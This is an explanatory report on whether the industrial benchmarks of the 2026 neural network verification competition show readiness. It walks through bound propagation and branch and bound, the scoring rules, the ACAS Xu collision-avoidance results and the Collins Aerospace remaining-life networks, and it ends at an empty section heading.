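# Industrial benchmarks in the neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP) as a measure of readiness

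## How the competition works and what a readiness measure would have to show

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between computer programs that try to prove or refute statements about neural networks within a time limit. A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as sensor readings or the pixels of an image, and passes them through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear steps to produce other numbers, such as a steering angle or a score for each kind of road sign. Training uses data to set the weights in those layers, and nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Developers mostly check such a network by running it on test cases. Verification aims to prove mathematically that a statement about the network holds for every input in a stated range, including untested ones.

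*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the first edition, in 2020, as a friendly comparison without a winner. It had five benchmarks, and eight teams ran their tools on their own hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered thirteen tools in the seventh edition, in July 2026, and that the organisers set them 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems.

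Some of these benchmarks are artificial puzzles for testing the tools. Others come from applications, including aircraft collision avoidance, equipment maintenance, road-sign recognition, database software and power grids. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace proposed one to give researchers a realistic case from future avionics. Whether good results on such a benchmark show that verification is ready for the application depends on what the tools do, how the competition counts their answers, and what "ready" means.

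### A small network, checked by hand

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to work by hand. An imaginary drone has a network with two inputs, the distance x to another aircraft and the angle y of its approach. Two neurons in the middle compute 2x + 3y and x + y. Each passes its result through a ReLU, the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output, a steering angle, is the first neuron's value minus the second's. It must never exceed 20 when x is between 4 and 6 and y is between 1 and 5.

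The least computationally intensive way to check this is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer. The value of 2x + 3y lies between 11 and 27, and that of x + y between 5 and 11. Their difference therefore lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22. Since 22 is above 20, the result is inconclusive. The upper bound of 22 is too loose because no single input produces both values used to calculate it. The first neuron reaches 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, while the second drops to 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1.

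So the tool splits the region, here by cutting the range of y at 3, and bounds each half separately.

| Range of y | 2x + 3y | x + y | Bounds on the output | Is 20 respected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (whole region) | 11 to 27 | 5 to 11 | 0 to 22 | not settled |
| 1 to 3 | 11 to 21 | 5 to 9 | 2 to 16 | yes |
| 3 to 5 | 17 to 27 | 7 to 11 | 6 to 20 | yes |

The limit holds on both halves, and together they cover the region, so a few lines of arithmetic prove the requirement for infinitely many inputs. This procedure, called branch and bound, splits an unsettled problem and bounds the parts until none is left unsettled.

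The same network shows why some properties take far longer to check than others. The true maximum of the output is 16, and on any rectangular piece the bound exceeds that piece's true maximum by the sum of the piece's two widths. A limit of 20 leaves a margin of 4, and one cut is enough. With a limit of 16.1, the piece around the worst corner must shrink until its widths add up to 0.1 or less, which takes twelve halvings. With a limit of 15, the requirement is false, and the tool can stop as soon as it tries the counterexample x = 6 and y = 5, where the output is 27 − 11 = 16.

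The example is too easy in one respect, because both ReLUs receive only positive numbers. They therefore change nothing, and the whole network reduces to x + 2y. Wang and colleagues propose carrying formulas through the layers instead of numbers, and a tool that does this gets the exact range of 6 to 16 without any splitting. The problem is harder when a neuron's input may be negative or positive, say anywhere from −3 to 5, because the ReLU then follows one formula on part of the region and another on the rest. A tool can enclose the bent curve between two straight lines, but this loosens the bounds. Or it can split on the neuron, treating negative and non-negative inputs as separate cases. Once it has split on every such neuron, only linear problems remain, and standard methods solve those exactly. Splitting is therefore exact (or "complete"), meaning that, given enough time, it either proves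 the property for every allowed input or finds an input that breaks it. This may take very long, since 50 neurons that need splitting allow about a quadrillion combinations of cases, but good bounds let a tool discard most of them without examining each one.

Whether to split inputs or neurons depends largely on the effective input dimension, the number of inputs that the property allows to vary. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 pieces, while halving each of thirty gives more than a billion. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that input splitting becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. PyRAT, one of the stronger tools in 2026, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. The effective dimension can be much smaller than the network's size suggests. The image benchmark VGGNet16 uses a single network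 with 138 million parameters, but its properties range from a change to one pixel to a change to all 150,528 input values.

### Instances, benchmarks and verdicts

An instance, in the competition's vocabulary, is one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances that someone submits together. The property itself has two halves, a precondition φ that describes the allowed inputs and a postcondition ψ that describes the acceptable outputs. As Brix and colleagues set it out, the claim about a network N is

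for every input x: if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ.

VNN-LIB, the competition's file format for properties, instead describes a violation, which is an x that satisfies φ while N(x) fails ψ. In the results tables, "unsat" (unsatisfiable) therefore means that the tool reports that no such x exists, and the property counts as *proved*. "Sat" means that the tool has returned such an x, and the property counts as *refuted*. Any other result counts as *undecided*.

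A failed search for a counterexample also belongs under "undecided", because one may still exist. Most tools begin with such a search, a quick attack on the network, since it takes little compute and sometimes settles the question immediately by finding a counterexample.

Not every entrant is an exact verifier. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately minimal baseline. It runs an attack, then bound propagation without splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither succeeds. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples the network and searches for extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "unsat" answers as high-confidence but unsound, meaning that it may report a false property as proved. The rules allow this and rely on the scoring to deter it.

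### The rules in 2026

Anyone with networks and properties to share can propose a benchmark. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, asked for proposals by early May, with a vote at the end of that month. The participants who enter tools do the voting, according to the VNN-COMP site, so they help choose the benchmarks their tools are scored on. In 2025 each tool team had one vote. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the voters support it, and into the extended track if it has less support but at least one vote. The organisers score both tracks. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks and the extended track had six.

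Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets the time limit for each instance, and these limits should total at most six hours. In 2026, two benchmarks exceeded this cap. The limits total 15 hours for LinearizeNN, on aircraft taxiing, and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf, on power grids. Most benchmarks kept to the cap, so those with many instances allow little time for each. safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark, has 1,080 instances with a limit of 20 seconds each, while an aerospace benchmark with six instances allows an average of an hour. "Undecided" therefore always means undecided within a limit that the proposer chose to fit a competition schedule, whereas an engineer with one network to certify could let the computer run for a week.

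The organisers run all the tools themselves, on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team can choose a machine with many processor cores and no graphics processor, or either of two machines with a graphics processor and fewer cores. Ten of the thirteen tools used the same machine, with 32 virtual cores and a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. Machines of this class cost around three dollars an hour in 2022, according to Brix and colleagues. The results therefore don't require a supercomputer, but they do depend on expert settings, which teams may adjust for each benchmark.

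A correct answer, whether a proof or a refutation, earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an undecided instance earns nothing. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide a valid counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it, with some allowance for rounding. Speed does not affect the score as long as the tool answers within the time limit. In 2021, however, the two fastest tools on an instance received bonus points, and a refutation that a simple attack could find earned one point instead of ten.

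α,β-CROWN, which a group at the University of Illinois leads, won the regular track in 2026 with 2,344.0 points out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT, from the French institute CEA-List, followed at some distance with 1,813.6, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, with 1,725.5. Ladner and colleagues note that the best performers again combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, in essence the procedure from the drone example with much tighter bounds and very many pieces at once.

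### Score, solve rate and blank cells

These totals are sums of benchmark scores, and a benchmark score is easy to misread. It compares a tool with the best tool:

benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points).

The solve rate is the share of the instances that the tool decides:

solve rate = 100 × (proved + refuted) / (all instances).

On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN decided 36 of 45 instances, or 80%, but it scored 100 because no other tool did better. All 36 answers were refutations, so the tool did not prove that a network satisfied the required property in any instance. A reader who saw only the score might think road-sign recognition was a solved problem.

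The tool with the higher solve rate can also get the lower score. SoundnessBench is an artificial benchmark with hidden counterexamples, meant to catch tools that give wrong answers. α,β-CROWN decided 59 of its 60 instances correctly (98.3%) and got the last one wrong, which left it with 590 − 150 = 440 points. Vibecheck decided only 53 but made no mistakes, and its 530 points were the highest total. Scores are percentages of the highest total, so α,β-CROWN scored 83.0. The penalty makes sense for ranking tools, because a wrong proof is worse than no proof. But the counts of proved, refuted and undecided instances, not the score, show how much of a problem verification can handle.

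Totals over all benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a high total is very little evidence about any particular application. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 94%, but nearly a third of those instances belong to safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and only 69 come from the power-grid benchmark.

Runtimes also need careful interpretation. Ladner and colleagues list a time for each tool on each instance, or a dash where there is none. A dash may indicate a timeout, a crash, an "unknown", or a network that the tool cannot process. Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and SobolBox returns "unknown" whenever more than 21,201 inputs vary. A row of dashes can mean that the problem is hard, or only that few developers have added support for some operation in the network. The effect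 is the same for someone who needs an answer today, but missing support is a programming problem and may be fixed within a year.

### What readiness would mean

Readiness is the extent to which people can rely on a method for a real task, at the scale and for the properties that the task needs. Engineers measure something similar with technology readiness levels. NASA credits its researcher Stan Sadin with devising the first scale, which had seven levels, in 1974. The agency extended it to nine levels in the 1990s. NASA's systems-engineering directive, *NPR 7123.1D*, defines the technology readiness level as "a scale against which to measure the maturity of a technology", from basic research at level 1 to operations at level 9. *Appendix VIII* from GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, places laboratory demonstrations at around level 4 and reserves level 9 for technology that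 has operated successfully, as part of a product, in its intended environment.

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* describes the intermediate steps for software. At level 2, developers have coded the basic principles and run experiments with synthetic data. By level 5, a complete system works in a relevant environment. Level 6 requires prototypes that handle full-scale realistic problems, and level 8 requires thorough debugging and full integration with the operational system. Moving up mostly means handling larger, more realistic problems and working with other systems, so better performance on the same laboratory problem does not by itself raise the level.

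VNN-COMP does not assign readiness levels, and attaching one to a benchmark result would be false precision. The scale is still useful as a warning against inferring readiness from the number of tools that solve a benchmark. SAT ReLU, which encodes random logic formulas as networks, is a level 2 kind of experiment even though four tools solved all of it in 2026. NASA (2023) also reports that, in its own ratings, technologists overestimated readiness and assessors were unclear about the requirements, so a technology might be qualified for Earth orbit but not for the surface of Mars. A proof about a network is similarly limited to the network, property and range of inputs it covers.

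To judge a benchmark result, it helps to know how many instances the tools decide and how fast, how many of those decisions are proofs, how many tools achieve this, and how closely the network and property match the real application.

A longer time limit might let the tools decide some of the undecided instances, but it would not let them decide all of them. Before the 2026 competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness checks of image classifiers that their developers had trained specifically to be easy to verify. With 1,000 seconds for each check, 2,994 remained undecided, including 14% of the checks on the worst of the six networks. How fast a tool needs to be depends on its use. A check before certification can take days, while a developer who wants to verify every retrained version of a network will want an answer within minutes.

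Proofs need to be considered separately because the competition gives the same score for a proof and a refutation, although the two are usually not equally useful in an application. A refutation helps a developer by identifying a concrete fault, but it gives no assurance to anyone who has to approve the system. Refutations also tend to be easier to find. In the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 with its basic attack, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but it produced only 544 proofs against 1,982. However, the mix within a benchmark depends partly on its proposers. For ViT, a benchmark of small image-recognition transformers, they removed the instances on which an attack had succeeded and those that simple bounds could prove, so its results consist of difficult proofs and open cases.

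If only one tool can solve a benchmark, a user depends on one group's code and can't check its results against another tool's. On the malware-classification benchmark MalBeWare, α,β-CROWN decided all 150 instances and five other tools decided at least 148, including SuperSimple with 149. There were fewer alternatives on a benchmark that Kaulen built from his hard robustness checks, where α,β-CROWN decided 38 of 60 instances, Vibecheck decided 33, and no other tool decided more than 20. Agreement between tools is somewhat weaker evidence than the number of tools suggests, because several use the same published methods, and SuperSimple even uses the software library on which α,β-CROWN is based.

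Closeness to the application is the hardest of the four to quantify. Proposers often simplify a network so that the tools can handle it. The ViT transformers, for example, have two or three layers, and the proposers replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. Properties can be narrow too. Many are local, meaning they cover only a small region around one data point, such as all slight alterations of one photograph. Proving a hundred local properties leaves the inputs outside those regions unchecked. Even a property that covers the whole operating range concerns the network alone. Sasaki et al. point out in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, the report on a sister competition for control systems, that VNN-COMP deals with open-loop specifications, which require the network to produce acceptable outputs for given inputs. In a car that keeps its distance from the one ahead, each output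 changes the speed, which changes the next input, and the requirement that matters is that the two cars never touch.

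## Aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS Xu

Large commercial aircraft carry a system that warns pilots about nearby traffic and advises them how to avoid it. ACAS X is a newer design for the same job. Its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises only on horizontal turns. Its developers built it around a lookup table that assigns an advisory to each combination of sensor measurements. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. An array of 45 small networks takes up less than three megabytes.

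*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used the ACAS Xu networks to show that exact verification could work on a realistic problem. VNN-COMP still uses them, and they allow comparison over a longer period than any other benchmark in the competition.

### The networks and their properties

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The right advice also depends on the previous advisory and on the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. The designers allowed five previous advisories and nine time values, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Every network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories, and the system selects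 the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3 degrees per second.

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its precondition is

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- direction within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
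- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite,
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second, and intruder speed of at least 960.

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. At these speeds the aircraft close the gap in less than a second, so a network that violates the property could output "clear of conflict" just before a collision. The property is still rather weak, because it rules out only one absurd answer in a small part of the input space. It doesn't specify which way to turn, and even a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees in the time that remains.

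The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties on a single network, for a total of 186 instances. The table gives the 2026 verdicts beside Reluplex's average time per network in 2017, when Katz and colleagues ran properties 2, 3 and 4 on slightly fewer networks. Ladner and colleagues identify the instances only by number, but the pattern of verdicts shows that they are ordered by property.

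| Property | Requirement | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 | Reluplex, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 0 | 2.7 hours; 4 timeouts |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst option | 6 | 39 | 38 minutes |
| 3 | Intruder just ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | 3 | 11 minutes |
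| 4 | Intruder just ahead, flying the same way but slower: "clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | 3 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 1 | timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 11 hours |
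| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 5.5 hours |

### From days to seconds

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, to networks with ReLUs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, the value before the function and the value after it, and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that returns its input unchanged. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. The search starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5. This makes one ReLU inconsistent, because its value after the function is 0.5 but its value before is still 0. Raising the value before the function repairs the ReLU but violates the equation that ties that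 value to the network's input. Raising the input to 0.5 satisfies that equation too, which solves the task without splitting on any neuron. On the real networks, Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times.

Reluplex was a large advance on general-purpose solvers. Katz and colleagues tested several of those solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and the best of the others solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The ten properties were much harder. Reluplex solved 166 of 171 queries, and those 166 took about ten days of running time in total.

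Wang and colleagues reported in 2018 that their tool was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. It expressed the bounds as formulas and split the input ranges, and it ran on an ordinary eight-core machine.

By 2026 the time limit for each instance was 116 seconds, chosen only so that all 186 instances would fit into the competition's six hours. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, decided every instance, with 139 proofs and 47 refutations. α,β-CROWN typically took one or two seconds for a proof and a third of a second for a refutation. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, took Vibecheck 8.4 seconds and PyRAT 10.3. PyRAT's times for the whole benchmark total about five minutes. The organisers subtract each tool's startup time, which was 7.5 seconds for PyRAT and 5.6 for α,β-CROWN, longer than most of the checks took.

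The slowest instances include two proofs of property 2. α,β-CROWN took 12.9 seconds and Vibecheck 18.1 on one, and PyRAT took 25.4 on the other, less than a quarter of the time limit. Better hardware explains some of the progress since 2017, but probably not most of it. The Stony Brook University tool nnenum proved property 6 in 36 seconds without a graphics processor.

Users do not have to rely on the three best tools, since nine exact or bound-based tools each proved at least 44 of the 45 instances of property 1. The benchmark has become too easy to separate the leaders, and Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University now use some of its instances to build a harder one. Their program, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify.

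### What the refutations mean

Most of the 47 refutations do not reveal a dangerous fault in the collision-avoidance system. Six concern properties 3 and 4 on three networks that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out. Those networks apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation. An intruder just ahead will then pass above or below, so "clear of conflict" is a sensible answer. The same group later checked the properties on all 45 networks, and the competition follows that version.

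Another 39 refutations concern property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues had found many of these violations, and the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so if the previous advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can score badly even when the intruder is far away. This explains 34 of the 39 cases. In the other five, the previous advisory was itself "clear of conflict", so the bias cannot explain them. The original experiments did not test property 2 in that setting.

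The other two refutations are more informative. For property 8, Reluplex had found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. Property 7 covers every distance, direction and speed that its network accepts, and Reluplex could neither prove nor refute it. In 2026 α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, and five other tools also found one. The network can therefore advise a strong turn even when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds. SuperSimple's basic attack and SobolBox's sampling both missed this counterexample, so ordinary testing might well have missed it too.

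One earlier result also seems to have changed. Katz and colleagues reported that property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested and held on one. In the 2026 results, it failed on 34 of the same networks and held on two, and at least five tools agree on each proof. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and its developers warned that they could not guarantee soundness. Rounding is a plausible cause of the difference, though a small change in the property files could also explain it.

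### Why five inputs help

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Each of an ACAS Xu network's 300 neurons can be active or inactive, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Verifiers can avoid checking most of them by splitting the input space into boxes. The network has only five inputs, so the number of boxes stays manageable, and a graphics processor can bound the outputs for many boxes at once.

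Smaller boxes tighten the bounds and also leave fewer neurons whose input can be either negative or positive. When no such neurons remain, the network is linear over the box, and a tool can calculate its exact output range there.

The results of SuperSimple, which does not split at all, suggest how much splitting matters. It proved none of the 45 instances of property 1, where the intruder's direction and heading can take any value. PyRAT, which splits the inputs on small problems, proved each of them in less than three seconds. SuperSimple completed more than half of the proofs for properties 3 and 4, which confine the intruder to a small region. Property 4 also fixes the relative heading, so only four inputs vary.

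The size of the region matters for neuron splitting as well. Katz and colleagues also checked whether an ACAS Xu network gives the same advisory throughout a small neighbourhood of a chosen input. For one input, Reluplex needed six seconds when each coordinate could move by up to 0.01 and four hours when each could move by up to 0.1. The second neighbourhood has 100,000 times the volume of the first. ACAS Xu is a favourable case because, although its properties cover large regions, the regions have few dimensions and the networks are tiny.

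### Comparing two networks

Two benchmarks introduced in 2026, isomorphic_acasxu and monotonic_acasxu, test properties that involve more than one network or more than one run of the same network. Both need version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, which lets a property refer to several networks. The organisers had not obtained a description of either benchmark when they published the results, so the benchmarks' exact requirements have to be inferred from their names and from the VNN-LIB language.

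In that language, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define it, isomorphic networks have the same structure but may have different weights. A typical use is to check that a network still behaves in the same way after retraining, or after quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The first benchmark therefore presumably takes two versions N and N′ of an ACAS Xu network and asks for something like

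for every allowed input x: |N(x) − N′(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest acceptable difference. A developer who had retrained a network to repair property 8 would want such a guarantee for the regions where the old behaviour was fine.

Bounding the two networks separately does not work well. Suppose a score varies between 0 and 10 over some region in both versions. Separate bounds then allow a difference of up to 10, even if the versions are identical. A tool has to track how both outputs depend on the same input, and PyRAT's developers credit their success on the new properties to a representation that does this. Roy and colleagues expect large savings if a tool uses the structure two networks share to transfer bounds from one to the other.

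With an average time limit of about 100 seconds, α,β-CROWN decided all 50 instances, proving 46 and refuting four. PyRAT proved 40 and refuted none, Vibecheck decided 38, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, decided 32. No other tool decided any. As many as six of the proofs may therefore come from α,β-CROWN alone, so these results have much less independent confirmation than those for the original properties, although the networks are probably about the same size. They are still clear progress, because in 2017 Katz and colleagues tested robustness over all inputs by placing two copies of a network side by side, and they succeeded only with small networks.

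Monotonicity is a property of pairs of runs of the same network, and requires that an output never move in the wrong direction when a particular input increases. For example, one might expect the score for "clear of conflict" never to get worse as the intruder's distance grows. Four tools refuted all 50 instances of monotonic_acasxu, and CORA refuted 47. The tools can therefore find pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity, but because none of the answers was a proof, the results are no evidence that the tools could prove monotonicity for a network that had it. The refutations may not indicate faults in the network, since training it to imitate a table does not force its scores to rise or fall steadily, and a tiny dip between two table entries is enough for a counterexample.

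### The prototype and the aircraft system

The benchmark networks are research prototypes. When Katz and colleagues tested them, ACAS Xu was being developed mainly around the lookup table, and the networks were a possible replacement that would save memory. A proof about a network does not apply to the table, because the two can disagree, as the counterexample to property 8 showed. The competition still uses networks with that known fault, which is reasonable for a benchmark, although it would not be reasonable to install them in an aircraft.

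If a manufacturer wanted to install such networks, verification would be a valuable addition to the testing used in earlier certification work, which included 1.5 million simulated encounters. The 2026 tools could check all ten properties in minutes after each round of retraining.

Proving the benchmark's ten properties would not show that the aircraft stay apart, because these are open-loop properties, each about a single advisory from a single network, and none refers to a collision. In a real encounter, one advisory can change which of the 45 networks gives the next. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an existing analysis of the ACAS X table. That analysis identifies regions from which a collision cannot occur.

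## Predicting the remaining life of aircraft equipment: the Collins Aerospace benchmark

Aircraft operators have to decide when to inspect or replace bearings, pumps and engines as they wear out. A fixed schedule is simple, but it sends healthy parts to the workshop and can miss one that is wearing unusually fast. Condition-based maintenance relies on an estimate of each part's remaining useful life, the time before it can no longer perform within acceptable limits. Maintenance planners can use the estimate to schedule repairs, replace lubricant when necessary and inspect less often. Pilots could also receive it during a flight. If the estimate is too high, a failing part may stay in service, and if it is too low, the operator discards a good one.

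Collins Aerospace trained neural networks to estimate the remaining life of mechanical components such as bearings, and in 2022 it proposed three of them as a benchmark. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes the problem and points to public copies of the networks, the test data and the scripts that generate the properties.

The company's interest comes from certification. Airborne software normally has to pass tests that exercise all of its code, and engineers have to trace the code back to requirements. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins argues that neither demand means much for a neural network, because tests can too easily exercise the whole network and no single weight represents a design decision. Engineers therefore need other evidence that training has not introduced unintended behaviour. Cofer lists α,β-CROWN and other tools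 that did well in VNN-COMP among the possible sources, so the competition also helps the company find tools.

### Three networks and three kinds of requirement

Each network takes readings from a set of sensors at several successive time steps, 400 to 800 numbers in all, and returns a single number, the estimated remaining life. The networks are convolutional, so a neuron in an early layer receives input from only a small patch of the readings. They have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* that the networks have 5,500 to 28,000 neurons, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. The only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, which all the leading tools support.

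A robustness property limits how far the estimate may move when some readings are wrong. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives a general form for networks that predict quantities. Around a test point X there is a set Ω of nearby inputs, for instance all those within 5% of X, and there are lowest and highest acceptable outputs l(X) and u(X). The network f passes at X if

for every Z in Ω: l(X) ≤ f(Z) ≤ u(X).

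In the Collins benchmark, between 2 and 16 inputs vary, by 5% to 40%, while the others stay fixed. For example, an instance might allow four vibration readings to be up to 10% too high or too low, and require an estimate of 1,000 hours to stay between 900 and 1,100. This covers errors in a few isolated readings, but it may not cover a badly calibrated sensor, which would distort its reading at every time step and could affect more than 16 inputs.

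Monotonicity means that signs of greater wear never raise the estimate of remaining life. The benchmark shifts readings by 5% to 20% from a test point. In 2022 the VNN-LIB format could not refer to two runs of the same network, so the property presumably compares estimates for the shifted readings with a fixed number, the estimate at the test point. This is a weaker requirement than monotonicity. Suppose a network estimates 1,000 hours at the test point, 700 hours when the signs of wear increase by 5%, and 900 hours when they increase by 10%. The rise from 700 to 900 violates monotonicity, but the property still holds because both values are below 1,000. Checking a property that compares two runs, as in the new ACAS Xu monotonicity benchmark, would detect the rise.

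The third kind, an if-then property, gives ranges for the inputs and an expected range for the estimate. For example, if all the vibration readings are in the band typical of a badly worn bearing, the estimate must be below 100 hours. The ACAS Xu properties have the same form. The benchmark includes several if-then properties, with input ranges of different widths.

Ladner and colleagues give the effective input dimension as 400 to 800, but this looks like the full size of the input. Müller and colleagues give 2 to 200 for the same benchmark, which fits the descriptions of the properties better. Since at most 16 inputs vary in the robustness properties, the instances with up to 200 varying inputs must test the other two kinds of property.

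### Nearly solved in its first year

In 2026, eleven of the thirteen tools attempted the benchmark. Seven decided all 62 instances, proving 45 and refuting 17. The time limits averaged almost six minutes, but the competition's leading tool typically took about a second.

The tools had already come close in 2022, when six of them produced results.

| Tool (developer) | Proved, 2022 | Refuted, 2022 | Penalised answers |
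|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum (Stony Brook University) | 16 | 45 | 0 |
| MN-BaB (ETH Zurich) | 16 | 44 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN (several US universities) | 15 | 45 | 1 |
| VeriNet (Imperial College London) | 16 | 43 | 0 |
| PeregriNN (University of California) | 14 | 42 | 0 |
| CGDTest (University of Waterloo) | 1 | 42 | 15 |

The 2022 scoring also indicates how fast the tools were. The fastest tool on an instance earned two extra points, and the organisers counted any time below one second as one second, so several tools could share the bonus. nnenum, MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN each earned it on at least 56 instances. So many ties suggest that most instances already took these tools about a second or less, and nnenum ran without a graphics processor. The benchmark therefore shows little about how much faster verification has become since 2022. The main change is that users can now choose between seven tools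 that solve every instance.

The penalties show the risk of relying on a single tool. CGDTest, a testing program rather than a verifier, reported that one property held, although α,β-CROWN had found a genuine counterexample. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN because it had failed to save the counterexample to disk, and CGDTest's false result was apparently its only credited proof on this benchmark.

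The change in the balance of verdicts is harder to explain. About three quarters of the decided instances were refutations in 2022, and about three quarters were proofs in 2026. The description of the networks did not change, so the properties probably did. Collins's script chooses test points at random, so a new random seed produces new properties. If many instances share a few test points, a new seed could change most of the verdicts. In 2026 the organisers also began requiring counterexamples to satisfy the input constraints exactly, but that is unlikely to have removed 28 refutations. A labelling error is also possible, because the numbers of proofs and refutations nearly swapped. The increase from 16 proofs to 45 is not evidence that the tools became better at proving properties, because they decided almost every instance in both years.

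The networks have up to 90 times as many neurons as ACAS Xu but are easy to check, probably because most of the input stays fixed. A first-layer neuron has a constant value if no reading in its patch varies. Where readings do vary, the changes are small enough to leave many other neurons on one side of zero, so fewer need splitting. The result may not carry over to properties that let all 800 readings vary widely.

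### From engineering requirements to properties

In the engineering study behind the benchmark, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2024), Kirov, Rollini and colleagues turned requirements for the estimator, such as stability and monotonicity, into mathematical properties. Stability here means that small disturbances of the input cause only small changes in the output, which the competition calls robustness. Cofer instead uses "robustness" for the behaviour of a network on inputs near the edge of its intended operating conditions. An engineer who needed evidence about abnormal inputs would not get it from the competition's robustness proofs.

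Stability and monotonicity are global requirements, since the estimator should behave sensibly for every sensor history that a bearing could produce. To apply existing tools efficiently, Kirov and colleagues replaced each global property with a set of local properties at the points of the test dataset. They checked these in two steps, using abstract interpretation (a family of methods that includes bound propagation) and simulations that search for violations. This combination can leave a property undecided, but exact verifiers now settle all 62 of the benchmark's instances.

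Faster tools do not help with the step from local to global properties. Kirov and colleagues call their local properties representative, but they left testing this empirically and deriving limits on the error to future work. If only 16 of 400 inputs vary, the region that a proof covers has no volume in the 400-dimensional input space, and even a million such regions together would have none. Real sensor histories occupy only a small part of that space, so the test points may well represent them adequately, but showing this requires evidence about the data, separate from the proofs.

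Some requirements, such as complete and representative training data, cannot be written as properties of the network. In their joint work with the European aviation regulator, the Collins engineers used statistical methods to check data quality. Accuracy is also difficult to specify, because nobody knows the true remaining life for every possible input. A network that always output "1,000 hours" would satisfy every stability and monotonicity property, because its estimate never changes. If-then properties rule out such a network, but only where an engineer knows enough about bearings to say what the estimate should be.

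### What a refutation means

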